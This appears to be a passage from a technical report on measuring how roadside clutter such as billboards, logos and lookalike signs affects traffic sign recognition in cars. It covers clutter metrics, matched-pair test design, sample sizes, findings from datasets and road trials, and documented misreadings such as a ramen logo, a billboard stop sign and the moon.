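*H*c is the entropy of the object classes, *N* the number of objects, *H*s the entropy of their sizes, and *O* the overlap between their boxes, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. Detection became steadily worse as the score rose above 0.4. This result is less impressive because the team derived the weights from each component's correlation with detection accuracy, so the score would tend to follow accuracy anyway. The score also counts only labelled objects. Nearly everything of interest on a sorting line has a label, but an unlabelled billboard beside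 a road would add nothing to the score.

Other teams measure the background directly. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) compares a detector's recall with local clutter, crowding and the edge density outside the boxes that contain birds. *Why Domain Matters* (2026), on underwater detection, combines the densities of distinctive points and edges with a measure of fine detail in one background score. Both leave out the target's pixels. Clutter scores for road scenes should do the same, or a large, crisp sign will count as clutter.

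### Counts closer to the task

Four simple measures follow more directly from the ways clutter can cause errors: the number of lookalikes in view, the spacing between the sign and the nearest distractor, the contrast between the sign and its background, and the number of official signs per 100 metres. In an invented example, a 60 km/h sign 0.75 metres wide stands in front of a pale wall at a junction. A dark poster with a round red logo begins 0.6 metres to its right. A van with a round red badge is parked 2.4 metres to its left, and a pub further on has a round red sign. The last 150 metres of the approach have nine official signs and signals. The table gives the four measures from 50 metres away, first with the poster and then with it edited out.

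| Count | With poster | Without poster |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes in view | 3 | 2 |
| Gap to nearest distractor, in sign widths | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Signal-to-clutter ratio | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Official signs and signals per 100 m | 6 | 6 |

Lookalikes need a definition precise enough that two people counting them get the same number, such as "any object that has the sign's outline and main colour and is at least 10 pixels wide". Software can help, and *Robust Target-Related Clutter Metrics for Natural Images* describes measures of how closely a background's features resemble those of one target or a whole category of targets. The category version works even when the image contains no target, so it suits a street where the concern is false detections. Using the system under test to pick out the lookalikes would be circular, because the count would leave out any that it handles well.

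The tester measures the gap in the image, because that is what the detector receives. At 50 metres, a 0.6-metre gap covers 32 pixels and the sign covers 40, so the gap is 0.8 sign widths. If the distractor is nearer or farther than the sign, this value changes as the car approaches, so the tester has to state the distance at which it was measured.

The contrast measure comes from infrared imaging, where engineers look for small bright targets. *Infrared small target detection based on isotropic constraint under complex background* (2020) defines the signal-to-clutter ratio as

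SCR = |*I* − *μ*| / *σ*

where *I* is the target's peak brightness, *μ* the average brightness of the background around it, and *σ* the standard deviation of that background. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes the ratio as the inherent detectability of a target before any processing. For a road sign, the average brightness of the white face is a better choice than the brightest pixel. At the invented junction the face has a brightness of 200, and the background is a band two sign widths across. Without the poster, the band is plain wall, with an average of 180 and a standard deviation of 10, so the ratio is 20/10, or 2.0. The dark poster lowers the average to 160, which on its own would make the sign stand out more, but it raises the standard deviation to 52, and the ratio falls to 40/52, or about 0.8. A narrower band would give a different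 answer, so the width belongs in the report. The formula also ignores colour, and a red rim can stand out from a green hedge of the same brightness.

The count of official signs is mainly about relevance. Edquist counted the signs, signals and markings in each ten-second video clip and treated more than five as high. The density this limit represents depends on the vehicle's speed. Five in ten seconds is 3.6 per 100 metres at 50 km/h but 1.7 at 108 km/h, so a count by distance is easier to compare between roads.

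Nobody has yet shown how any of these counts relates to sign-reading errors. For now, they are useful for describing test scenes and deciding what to vary.

### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test uses two versions of one scene that differ only in clutter. The sign, its size in the image, the distance, the light and the car's speed stay the same, so a difference in errors must come from the clutter or from the method used to change it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies this idea to driving models, using pairs of images that isolate one concept at a time, such as whether an object is present or which way it faces. It also distinguishes cases where the visual information never reaches the model's last layer from those where it does but the model still answers wrongly. A developer with access to the network's internal values could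 make the same distinction for clutter, and the two faults would need different repairs.

Even a clean pair may differ in several ways at once. Removing the poster from the invented junction altered three of the four counts. If misses fall, the tester has shown that this poster did harm, which may be all a road authority needs to know. To find out why, the tester needs further versions. Moving the poster away from the sign changes the gap but not the number of lookalikes, while replacing the round red logo with a blue square changes the number of lookalikes but not the gap.

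There are three practical ways to make the pairs.

Image editing is the cheapest method and gives the closest match. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) used it to make a large set of matched sign videos, adding 12 conditions such as rain, blur and a dirty lens to the same Belgian footage, each at five strengths. None of the conditions was roadside clutter, but the same design would work for it. They set the strengths by eye, so level 3 of one condition isn't necessarily as severe as level 3 of another. A clutter test could avoid that problem by using the counts above to set its levels.

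The main risk in editing is that the detector responds to traces of the edit, such as a soft seam or a missing shadow. The tester can check for this with a sham edit, cutting out a patch of plain wall of the same size and filling it in again. If errors change after the sham edit too, comparing the original and edited images doesn't isolate the effect of clutter. Large changes are harder to fake, and Edquist, who could not replace a whole background convincingly, had to photograph similar signs at two junctions instead. Editing also can't show how a bright display would have changed the camera's exposure, because the camera had already taken the picture.

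Simulation lets the tester control the whole approach, including distance and speed, and add distractors one at a time. Kondyli, Bhatt and Suchan (2020), in *Towards a Human-Centred Cognitive Model of Visuospatial Complexity in Everyday Driving*, built a grid of virtual scenes from one street for tests on people. Steps along one side of the grid add properties of the street itself, and steps along the other add properties of the objects in it. Testing a detector on the same grid would show whether two kinds of clutter together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. However, rendered images differ from photographs, and a detector trained on photographs may fail on them for reasons unrelated to clutter. The tester should first compare the detector's results on uncluttered rendered scenes with its results on real ones. Even if those results agree, simulation is more reliable for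 comparing versions of a scene than for estimating how often a real car would fail.

Covering a real billboard tests the complete car, with its own lens, exposure control and tracker. The test is slow, needs the owner's consent, and yields evidence about only a few places. Because the cover is still a large rectangle beside the road, the test measures the effect of the billboard's content, not its presence. Light and traffic change during the day, so the driver should run short blocks of covered and uncovered passes in random order instead of doing one kind in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Maps can also invalidate the test, because a car that displays the right speed limit may have taken it from its map after the camera missed the sign. To rule this out, the tester needs a log of what the camera system reported, or a temporary limit that the map doesn't contain.

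A sensible order is to screen many kinds of clutter by editing, test the harmful ones in simulation to study the vehicle's approach, and confirm the worst on a road. Failures a developer has already recorded can suggest where to begin. *GH-ESD* (2025) looks for groups of objects that a detector handles badly, using labels for background clutter, how closely an object's colour matches the background, and whether the object is real or a picture.

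### Scoring a pass

A test should report scores both per frame and per pass, where a pass is one approach to one sign. The per-frame score is the share of images in which the system found the sign. A pass counts as a success if the system has reported the right sign by the point where the car has to act, for instance 50 metres before the sign. Clutter may make a system miss a sign in many frames without making it fail any passes, because the tracker fills in the missing detections.

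*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) shows that a system's score can depend heavily on whether it is counted per sign or per clip. In about 35 minutes of driving through construction zones, the system passed 39 speed limit signs and read 21 of them, a recall of 54%. Yet in nine of the ten clips it read at least one sign, and its first successful reading came at the first or second sign it met. Because the limit is often posted more than once, a car could know the limit in those nine clips despite the missed signs. When the only sign stands in front of a billboard, the car has no later sign to read, so recall per sign is the relevant score for clutter.

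False detections need to be counted separately, per kilometre or per scene, because they may occur where there is no real sign. Half of the test scenes could contain distractors but no signs.

Recording the distance at which the system first reads the sign correctly is also useful, because it shows delays that a pass-or-fail score does not show. Testing for a delay also takes far fewer passes than testing for a change in that score. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 20 metres, about 126 pairs are enough to detect an average delay of 5 metres.

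### How many passes

If the system reads the sign on all 300 independent passes through cluttered scenes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than about 1%, because a system with a true miss rate of 1% would have a perfect record only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of the time. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of passes, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes. A single miss in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs 473 passes in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

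This calculation limits the failure rate, but it can't show that clutter made a difference, because it has nothing to compare with. Suppose the system misses 1% of signs in clean scenes and 2% in cluttered ones. If the two sets of scenes are unrelated, the number of passes needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. With miss rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 passes per condition and 4,600 in all.

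Pairing can reduce this number because some signs are hard to read in any surroundings. A faded sign that the system misses both with and without the poster says nothing about the poster. In an unpaired test, such signs add random variation, since one group may happen to contain more of them. In a paired test they cancel out, and only the pairs with different results count. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which the system misses only the cluttered version, and *c* the share in which it misses only the clean one. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, asks whether *b* is larger than *c* by more than chance would explain. The number of pairs it needs is approximately

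*n* = [1.96 √(*b* + *c*) + 0.84 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

All three rows below have miss rates of 1% and 2%. They differ in how many signs the system misses in both the clean and cluttered versions of a scene.

| Clean-scene misses that recur with clutter | *b* | *c* | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 0% | about 780 |
| Half | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,570 |
| Only as many as chance gives | 1.98% | 0.98% | about 2,320 |

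In the best case, the test needs about 1,560 passes in total, a third of the unpaired number. However, only about eight of the 780 pairs would have different results. Six such pairs, all with the miss in the same version, are the fewest that can count as significant, because the chance of that happening by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. If the two results in a pair are unrelated, as in the last row, pairing doesn't reduce the number of passes needed. Edited images should come close to the top of the table. Real passes on different days will fall lower, because glare or a passing lorry can cause a miss in either version.

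The tester won't know *b* and *c* beforehand and needs a pilot run to estimate them. If the test would still need too many passes, harder conditions can reduce the number. At a distance where the system misses 10% of clean signs and 20% of cluttered ones, an unpaired test needs about 200 passes per condition. It would show that clutter can do harm at that distance, but it wouldn't measure the rate on ordinary approaches.

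### Common mistakes

Comparing city streets with motorways does not isolate the effect of clutter, because speeds also differ. Lazar and colleagues found fewer misses in cities, probably because cars move more slowly there. Over the last 100 metres before a sign, a camera taking 30 frames a second captures about 216 frames at 50 km/h and 100 at 108 km/h, so the car in the city has about twice as many chances to detect the sign. The team also suggests that one missed sign counts for less in a city because there are more signs, but this explanation is weaker, since more signs also mean more opportunities to miss one. A fair comparison would use cluttered and uncluttered streets with the same speed and sign size.

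Treating frames as independent makes a test look much larger than it is. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a system that misses a sign in one will probably miss it in the next. If each approach supplies *m* frames and the results of any two have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of observations is the number of frames divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 300 approaches with 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 frames are worth about 580. Temel and colleagues' dataset has 896,700 images, but they all derive from 49 short videos cut from four longer recordings. It can show precisely how rain affects those scenes, but it is a small sample of roads. Similarly, 300 passes of one sign support a bound of 1% only for that sign. Running the same edited image twice usually adds no information, because most detectors return the same answer each time.

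A detector scores too well on test images it has already seen in training. Randomly splitting video frames between training and test sets almost guarantees inflated scores, because near-copies of the same frame end up in both. Inácio and colleagues reduced the overlap by splitting their footage into scenes of 200 frames and dropping the first five frames of each, which left a gap of about a second. Road signs stay in place for years, so splitting by time isn't enough for them, and the tester should keep all images of a given place in the same set.

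A matched-pair test can show a false effect or hide a real one if the detector was trained on the original images. For example, a tester might paste billboards into clean photographs from a public dataset. A detector trained on those photographs may do worse on the edited versions only because they are new to it, and the tester would wrongly attribute the drop to the billboards. If the originals contained billboards and the tester removed them, the detector may do worse on the clean versions for the same reason, which can hide real harm from the billboards. A buyer who can't find out what images a supplier trained on should photograph new sites.

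## What datasets and trials with production cars have found

The experiments that deliberately changed an object's surroundings used letters, animals, furniture and vehicles as the objects. Studies of road signs have mostly used roadsides as they were or kept them empty, and none of the main ones changed only the clutter between tests. They still show how often systems fail and give some clues to the causes. There is less evidence for traffic lights, since Polley and colleagues did not record what caused the false detections on their drives in Karlsruhe.

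### More than 2,500 hours of recorded driving

The largest set of results comes from Qualcomm, where Lazar and colleagues ran their full system on 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries, averaging about 41 seconds each. Trained annotators reviewed and corrected the sign labels in the recordings, and the team counted how many of the labeled signs the system missed.

| Condition | Sequences | Miss ratio |
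|---|---|---|
| All | 221,068 | 0.49% |
| Urban | 95,806 | 0.32% |
| Rural | 69,443 | 0.66% |
| Highway | 55,819 | 1.16% |
| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Dusk or dawn | 12,395 | 0.36% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |

Even if each sequence contained only one sign, the overall ratio would mean more than 1,000 missed signs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in this table.

Cities have the lowest miss ratio, which the team attributes to slower driving and the larger number of signs. The team also believes that detailed backgrounds cause most of the daytime misses, but if so, cities should have the highest ratio.

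Speed alone could explain why the system missed 0.32% of signs in cities and 1.16% on highways. A car at 50 km/h takes about 14 seconds to reach a sign 200 metres away, while a car at 108 km/h takes under 7. If each stretch of viewing time gave the system an independent chance to find the sign, doubling the time would square the probability of a miss, cutting the highway rate to about 0.01%. The chances aren't independent, because a sign behind a tree may stay hidden for several seconds, so driving slowly must help less than this. But extra time could still easily account for the urban rate. Clutter could even make signs considerably harder to detect in cities without the comparison showing it.

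The weather figures fit this explanation. All five rain and snow categories with more than 1,000 sequences had lower miss ratios than the 0.52% in clear weather, ranging from 0.27% in heavy snow to 0.44% in heavy rain. The Qualcomm team attributes the lower ratios to slower driving but published no speeds, so outsiders can't check this. Heavy snow might also lower the ratio by hiding some of the background.

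The number of signs does not explain the low urban ratio well, but it changes what that ratio means. Averaging the three road types in proportion to their sequences gives 0.64%, above the reported overall figure of 0.49%, probably because the overall figure weights every sign equally and city sequences contain more signs. If rural and highway sequences have equal numbers of signs, the urban ones must contain about 70% of all signs, or roughly three times as many per sequence as the others. Urban sequences, which make up 43% of the total, would then account for about 46% of the missed signs. If the sequences are also of similar length, the system missed about as many signs per hour in cities as elsewhere.

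### Day against night

The night figure of 0.17% is lower than the figure for any type of road, so a larger share of city driving at night can't explain it alone. If darkness made no difference, the figure would be about 0.32% even if all the night driving were in cities.

Lazar and colleagues offer two reasons for the low figure. Cars drive more slowly at night, and headlights make retroreflective signs stand out against a dark background. The second reason is partly about clutter, since darkness hides most of the roadside. But headlights also brighten the sign, and the data can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require lighting the background at night without changing the sign, or photographing signs by day with the background masked.

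The annotators' difficulty with distant signs in the dark adds another doubt, because a sign that both they and the system overlooked would not count as a miss. Suppose the annotators confirmed 100,000 signs at night and the system missed 170 of them. If both overlooked another 503 signs, about half a percent of the total, the true miss ratio would be 0.67%, the same as by day. Annotators presumably overlook some signs in daylight too, so they would have to overlook more than half a percent at night to erase the difference, but the comparison is still too fragile to support a conclusion about clutter.

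### Why a car on the road might do worse

The Qualcomm pipeline appears to be at least partly a tool for labelling recorded data. Its tracker fills gaps by interpolation, which only works once the sign has reappeared in a later frame. One version of the team's three-dimensional detector combined ten lidar sweeps taken after the frame being processed. The main detector also merges lidar data from several frames, but the paper doesn't specify whether these include later ones. The paper also gives no processing time. It discusses the lighting results partly as a check that training labels don't favour certain conditions.

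This matters for clutter because a system with later frames available can wait for a clear view and work backwards, while a live system has to act with the lorry still in front of the sign. The 0.49% figure is therefore better read as the miss ratio the method can achieve on recordings than as that of a car in traffic.

The ratio also does not account for how far away the system detects a sign. If a billboard delayed detection from 150 metres to 30, the sign would still count as detected. The team did not publish the number of false detections over the 2,500 hours, which would include any lookalikes the system mistook for signs.

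It is also unclear whether the miss ratio includes hidden signs. The paper describes a filter that removes signs with obscured features from the detection benchmarks, so that poor visibility does not lower the scores, but elsewhere it describes evaluating every object within 200 metres without filtering. If the filter was applied to the miss ratio, the figures would leave out much of the harm done by parked vans and foliage. Qualcomm could measure the effect of at least one kind of clutter by calculating a miss ratio for each of the five levels its occlusion classifier already assigns to signs, from fully visible to fully covered.

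In the same study, a detector trained on a public dataset from 14 European countries reached an average precision of 0.55 on that dataset but 0.38 on Qualcomm's worldwide data. Both datasets use the same sensor configuration, so the loss came from differences in the roads and signs. Training on Qualcomm's own data then raised the score to 0.65. The earlier drop reflects both unfamiliar sign designs and unfamiliar backgrounds, in unknown proportions, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to clutter. It does mean that a supplier's results from one country are weak evidence about performance in another.

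### Signs with the background cut away

Zhao and colleagues assembled TS-1M, a worldwide dataset of about 1.27 million traffic sign images, some of them copies with altered colours, angles or sharpness. They say they cropped the images to the sign to reduce interference from the background. The original pictures came from city streets, rural roads and highways, but the main results compare regions, rare signs and small images, not types of scene.

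Such a dataset can provide a baseline for errors without a cluttered background. Zhao and colleagues trained 19 models, which identified between 91.6% and 95.3% of the test signs. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the range was 83.3% to 93.1%. The best model in both tests was CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Its error rate rose from 4.7% on all signs to 6.9% on the small ones. For ConvNeXt, the best conventional network, it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%.

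If a car misreads 5% of the signs on a busy street, clutter may therefore have caused none of the errors. The comparison is rough, because the models had to choose among 454 categories, many of them rare, and a production car usually handles far fewer. But it shows why a clutter test needs its own scenes without clutter. Without them, a tester would blame the surroundings for errors that the system also makes on isolated signs.

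### Damaged images

Before datasets of this size existed, researchers tested robustness mainly by degrading images of signs. The most instructive example is CURE-TSD, a set of matched videos that Temel and colleagues built from Belgian footage. Its 12 conditions are rain, snow, haze, shadow, darkening, overexposure, noise, loss of colour, a dirty lens, video compression errors and two kinds of blur.

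The team averaged the results of the two best entries in a 2017 competition. The 12 conditions reduced precision by 29% and recall by 68%, compared with the same videos without damage. Compression errors and overexposure did the most harm. These percentages are now mostly of historical interest because the systems did poorly even on the undamaged videos, where one found 29% of the signs and the other only 7%.

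Two of the conditions resemble clutter. Dirt on the lens hides parts of the scene, as a pole or branch would, and it cut average recall by 71%. The simulated shadow is a set of dark vertical stripes, a little like the shadow railings might cast, and it cut recall by 21%, the smallest loss of any condition. But both cover the whole image, including the sign, so neither tests what happens when an object stands beside a sign without covering it.

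Lens blur raised the recall of the second system by 11%, from about 0.07 to 0.08. Temel and colleagues suggest that blur can remove fine detail that causes false detections. That would be a sign that clutter affects the system, because fine background detail is a form of clutter. But fewer false detections should have raised precision, which instead fell by 17%. The gain of one percentage point in recall, on 15 test videos, may also be little more than noise.

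In the test without colour, the first system found no signs, while the second lost only 10% of its already low recall, so the two evidently relied on different features. Detectors probably also differ in how they respond to clutter. Red logos might cause errors in one and round shapes in another, so a billboard that proves harmless to one make of car needs testing with others.

Temel's team also found that they could rank the losses in recall fairly well by how strongly each condition changed the picture. They subtracted the original video from the altered one and measured the strength of the difference across all levels of detail. The rank correlation between this measure and recall had a magnitude of 0.85. The method is unlikely to work for clutter, because a small red logo changes few pixels but may cause a false detection, while repainting a whole wall changes many and may have no effect.

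### Road trials in Australia and New Zealand

Trials with production cars test the complete system, including its camera, software and display. One of the broadest studies is *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018) by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies. The team drove a range of modern vehicles on motorways and local roads in Melbourne, Sydney and Auckland. It also set up scenes on a test track, where manufacturers could bring vehicles that were not yet on sale.

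On the track, the team could also record the camera system's output separately from the map data that had complicated the road trials.

Austroads' *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles* (2018) summarises the findings, though without error rates:

- The cars could not read electronic signs consistently, including those on gantries.
- Signs near motorways, on side roads and off-ramps, were a key source of trouble.
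- The cars mistook many advisory signs for legal limits and ignored qualifications attached to signs.
- Nonstandard signs also caused problems.

The findings about side roads and advisory signs both involve designed clutter, and they affected production cars. Limits posted on off-ramps can cause errors of relevance, and an advisory speed sign on a bend looks enough like a speed limit sign to act as an official lookalike. Transurban, a toll-road operator, lists conditional speed limits, road surface conditions and line marking in tunnels among the new findings of its own trials on Sydney's orbital motorways.

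The trials show that such errors happen in ordinary traffic, which is enough to justify looking for them at a particular junction. But none of this work measured the size of the effect. To do that, the teams would have had to cover the off-ramp sign, or turn it away from the motorway, and drive past again. A road agency can't use the trials to decide how far from the motorway a sign has to be.

The choice of roads also limited what the trials could find. Austroads' *Trials of Driver Assistance Systems* lists Australian trials on Melbourne's EastLink, Monash, CityLink and Tullamarine motorways, the Sydney Orbital Network, most of Brisbane's urban motorways and a rural highway in Western Australia. Motorways have many official signs and few shopfronts, so trials there were more likely to reveal problems with clutter from official signs than from shopfronts. The scarcity of reports about shop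 signs is therefore not evidence that they are harmless.

### Electronic signs are a separate problem

Electronic signs caused difficulties in several of these trials, but clutter was probably not the cause. Dron (2018) describes tests on EastLink in late 2017, in which cars with Level 2 driver assistance had little trouble with fixed metal signs but struggled with electronic ones in its tunnels, where there is very little roadside clutter.

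The LEDs in an electronic sign flicker faster than people can see, and a camera's exposure may catch some of them while they are dark, so that part of a digit is missing from the image. Different sections of one sign can also flicker out of step. Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden (2020), in *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs*, report that vehicle manufacturers commonly named flicker as a problem and that it appears to be the biggest obstacle to reading these signs. But ConnectEast, which operates EastLink, found nothing wrong with the refresh rate of the signs in its tunnels and thought the manufacturers needed to improve their cars.

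The two positions can be reconciled, because flicker in an image depends on the camera's exposure as well as the sign's pulses. A sign can therefore meet its specification and still be unreadable to some cars. Chidambara Raj and colleagues note that the industry had no agreed way of measuring flicker at the time. Whichever side is right, the fault comes from how the sign and camera interact, so it would remain on an empty road. A clutter test that uses electronic signs on busy roads and fixed signs on quiet ones will confuse the effects of flicker with those of clutter, so testers should use the same type of sign throughout.

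### Seventeen cars on an empty road

A Croatian test published in 2021 came closer to a controlled experiment than the road trials did, but it controlled the face of the sign and excluded roadside clutter. Researchers borrowed 17 cars from 14 brands, 12 of them built in 2020, and drove them along a campus road at the University of Zagreb at 40 to 60 km/h, in sunny weather and with no other traffic. They put up new signs at least 100 metres apart, in places with nothing nearby that might disturb the cameras.

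Seven of the signs counted towards the results, four of them speed limits and three bans on overtaking. Each car drove past them once with the signs unaltered and once with each of eight alterations, which gave 119 readings per version and 1,071 in all.

| Sign face | Correct | Wrong | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Red rim covered in black | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Small changes to the symbol, first version | 20% | 27% | 53% |
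| Small changes to the symbol, second version | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Last digit or car symbols covered, or symbols mirrored | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| Half the face covered, or graffiti | 0–2% | 0–2% | 98–100% |

The 22% of unaltered signs that went unrecognised overstates the cars' failures, because some of the cars weren't designed to display bans on overtaking. There were also six wrong readings, including a 90 that a car displayed as 30. The signs were new and in good light, with nothing around them, so clutter can't have caused these errors, just as it can't have caused those on the cropped signs in TS-1M.

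The type of error on the altered signs depended on how much of the message survived. Small changes, such as a strip of paper that made a 60 look like an 80, caused the most wrong readings. People might have misread some of those signs too, so the 27% doesn't measure machine weakness alone. When black paper covered either half of the face, the cars almost always gave no reading, whereas the systems built on GPT-4o in the occlusion test by Noe and colleagues guessed the missing part. A blank display is probably safer for a driver than a wrong number, but either is a problem for an automated vehicle that needs the limit.

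Half-covering a sign also imitates a parked van or an overgrown branch blocking it, so this part of the test is relevant to one kind of clutter. But a real obstruction usually shifts relative to the sign as the car approaches and may reveal the rest of it, while the paper covering the sign stayed in place throughout. The result therefore applies best to signs that never come fully into view.

The cars also differed from one another by more than chance would explain, both on the unaltered signs and on three of the altered versions. That fits the contrast between the two systems in CURE-TSD. A trial with one or two car models is therefore weak evidence about traffic as a whole. The cars in this test are also now about six years old.

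### Overhead and roadside signs in Virginia

*Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits* (Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest complaint about clutter in any of these trials, although the team wasn't studying clutter. In the spring of 2021, the Virginia Tech team made eight trips of about 300 miles (480 km) each, mostly on freeways in Virginia and North Carolina. They mounted two GoPro cameras on a car and collected images of signs at 100 locations, from 200, 400 and 500 feet (61, 122 and 152 metres).

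Kassing and colleagues had planned to have Tesseract, a general text-recognition program, read the signs and to score the share of letters it got right. Most of its output was letters and symbols that did not appear on the signs. The researchers point out that the daytime images contained a lot of visual clutter, with other text on commercial signs and vehicles, and that Tesseract works best on documents and licence plates.

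This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact. Running the program again on images cropped to the sign would have shown whether the other text was to blame, but the team reports no such test. The program also failed on night images, where dim lettering was the likelier cause. A driving system that reads text from whole images could well have the same trouble with competing text. A dedicated sign reader locates the sign first, which removes most of that text before it starts reading.

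The software was not in use, so a person scored how easily the letters could be read, from 0 for illegible to 5 for very easy. The results therefore describe what the cameras captured, and their link to machine performance is an assumption. Overhead signs averaged 4.33 by day and 2.23 at night, while roadside signs averaged 3.98 by day and 0.52 at night. Daytime legibility rose with letter size up to about 12 inches (30 cm) and then levelled off.

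The daytime advantage of overhead signs was significant only for letters of 8 and 10 inches, which scored 4.23 overhead and 3.53 at the roadside. Some of this advantage may be due to colour rather than position, because nearly all the yellow warning signs stood at the roadside, and they had the lowest scores of any colour. However, the scores probably understate one benefit of overhead mounting. The team found that heavy traffic often blocked the camera's view of roadside signs, whereas only a very tall vehicle would hide an overhead one. A sign missing from the image gets no legibility score, so the average leaves out the worst effect of situational clutter.

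The daylight results seem to contradict Qualcomm's. Small letters scored 2.60 under overcast skies and 4.41 in very bright sun. If strong light harms sign reading by making the background more visible, as Lazar and colleagues propose for detection, the scores should have been lower in bright sun. The results differ even more at night, when the Qualcomm system missed the fewest signs but most of the Virginia images were illegible.

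Two differences between the studies probably explain this. First, a sign only has to stand out to be found, which headlights and a dark background help with, while reading its letters requires a sharp image. Second, motion blurred the GoPro images in the dark, and Kassing and colleagues recommend more sensitive cameras for future work. The low scores at night therefore mainly reflect those cameras and don't weaken the case that darkness makes signs easier to detect. The better legibility in sunshine doesn't rule out camouflage either, because a person who already knows which sign to read doesn't need to search for it.

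### Was clutter the controlled variable?

The first two rows of the table cover laboratory work on other objects, for comparison.

| Study | What changed between tests | Clutter in the scene | Clutter controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding experiments | Letters or digits beside a target | Added on purpose | Yes, but not with road signs |
| Zlotnikov and colleagues | Background behind everyday objects | New surroundings, no added distractors | In part, and not with road signs |
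| Lazar and colleagues | Road, light and weather, several at once | Present | No |
| Temel and colleagues | One of 12 kinds of image damage | Present, the same in every version | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Region, rarity and image size | Mostly cropped out | No |
| Austroads road trials | Site, type of sign and make of car | Present | No |
| Croatian test of 17 cars | Face of the sign | Absent | No, though half-covered signs imitate occlusion |
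| Kassing and colleagues | Position, distance, light and lettering | Present | No |

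## Billboards, logos and stray lights that cars have mistaken for something else

In the road trials, clutter was at most one of several possible causes of an error. The cause can be clearer in individual incidents, because sometimes the car misread the clutter itself, such as a printed stop sign or the moon. Most of the evidence for these incidents comes from owners' photos and videos.

In each case, more information about the object could have exposed the mistake. Five checks matter:

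- Depth: how far away is the object, and is it solid or flat?
- Size: is it as large as the real thing would be at that distance?
- Position: is it where a real sign, signal or vehicle could be?
- Map agreement: does the map show a sign or signal there?
- Relevance: would it apply to this car if it were real?

The missing checks named below are inferences from the cars' behavior, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a car lacked a check or ran it and overruled the result.

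### Printed signs and logos

The logo of Tenkaippin, a Japanese ramen chain, is a red disc with a white brushstroke across it, much like a no-entry sign. SoraNews24 (2018) published photos that two Honda owners had posted, in December 2017 and September 2018, of their dashboards showing a no-entry sign in response to the logo. The cars only displayed the sign and did not brake. Two owners reported the same error months apart, so a single faulty camera is unlikely to be the cause. The cars did not check whether the apparent sign was at the entrance to a road, where a no-entry sign belongs, or on a restaurant.

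Honda warns owners in *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* that signboards and structures similar in colour or shape to a sign can make the system display signs that do not exist. This warning is better evidence than the photos because a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate such a fault, but the page doesn't give an error rate.

In April 2020, Tesla released an opt-in beta feature that makes its cars respond to traffic lights and stop signs. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) describes a video from soon afterwards, in which a car on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road began to slow for a roadside Burger King sign and then carried on. The car had apparently corrected its first reading after a closer view or a later check. Checking the detection against a map that recorded stop signs could have prevented even the slowdown.

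*Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the car as slowing and stopping, but its explanation for classing the event as a hazard instead of an incident mentions only a temporary slowdown. The monitor chose that rating because nobody was harmed. AI generated the entry's text from news coverage, so it adds no independent evidence. Tesla later fixed the error with a software update.

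The best-documented case involving a printed sign dates from April 2021. Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on, and after a few drives he noticed a billboard with a stop sign on it. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that in his follow-up video the car slows from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a full stop in the middle of the road. The repeated braking is stronger evidence than a single clip, but it falls short of a matched-pair test because neither Futurism nor Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* reports a pass with the billboard covered.

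The car probably did not check the stop sign's physical size. The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses, and Jalopnik estimated that the police officer pictured beside the sign was about 20 feet (6 metres) tall. If the designer enlarged the sign as much as the officer, it was about 2.5 metres wide. At 100 metres, a sign that wide looks as large as a real 0.75-metre stop sign at 30 metres, so a car that knew the true distance could have rejected it. The sign's position inside a larger panel was another clue. However, Jalopnik warns that a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one.

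### Lights that were not signals

In 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video in which his car repeatedly mistook a low, yellow moon for a yellow traffic light while he drove along a highway. A second owner replied with a similar video. Business Insider also mentions owners' reports of cars mistaking the sun for a red light.

The system that mistook the moon for a signal did not check depth, which even a single camera can estimate while the car is moving. The moon is about half a degree wide. In the example camera from earlier sections, it would cover about 23 pixels, the same as a 0.3-metre signal lamp 34 metres away. After another 20 metres of driving, a real lamp would have more than doubled in width in the image, while the moon would have stayed the same size. A map showing no signal at that point would also have been evidence against a signal.

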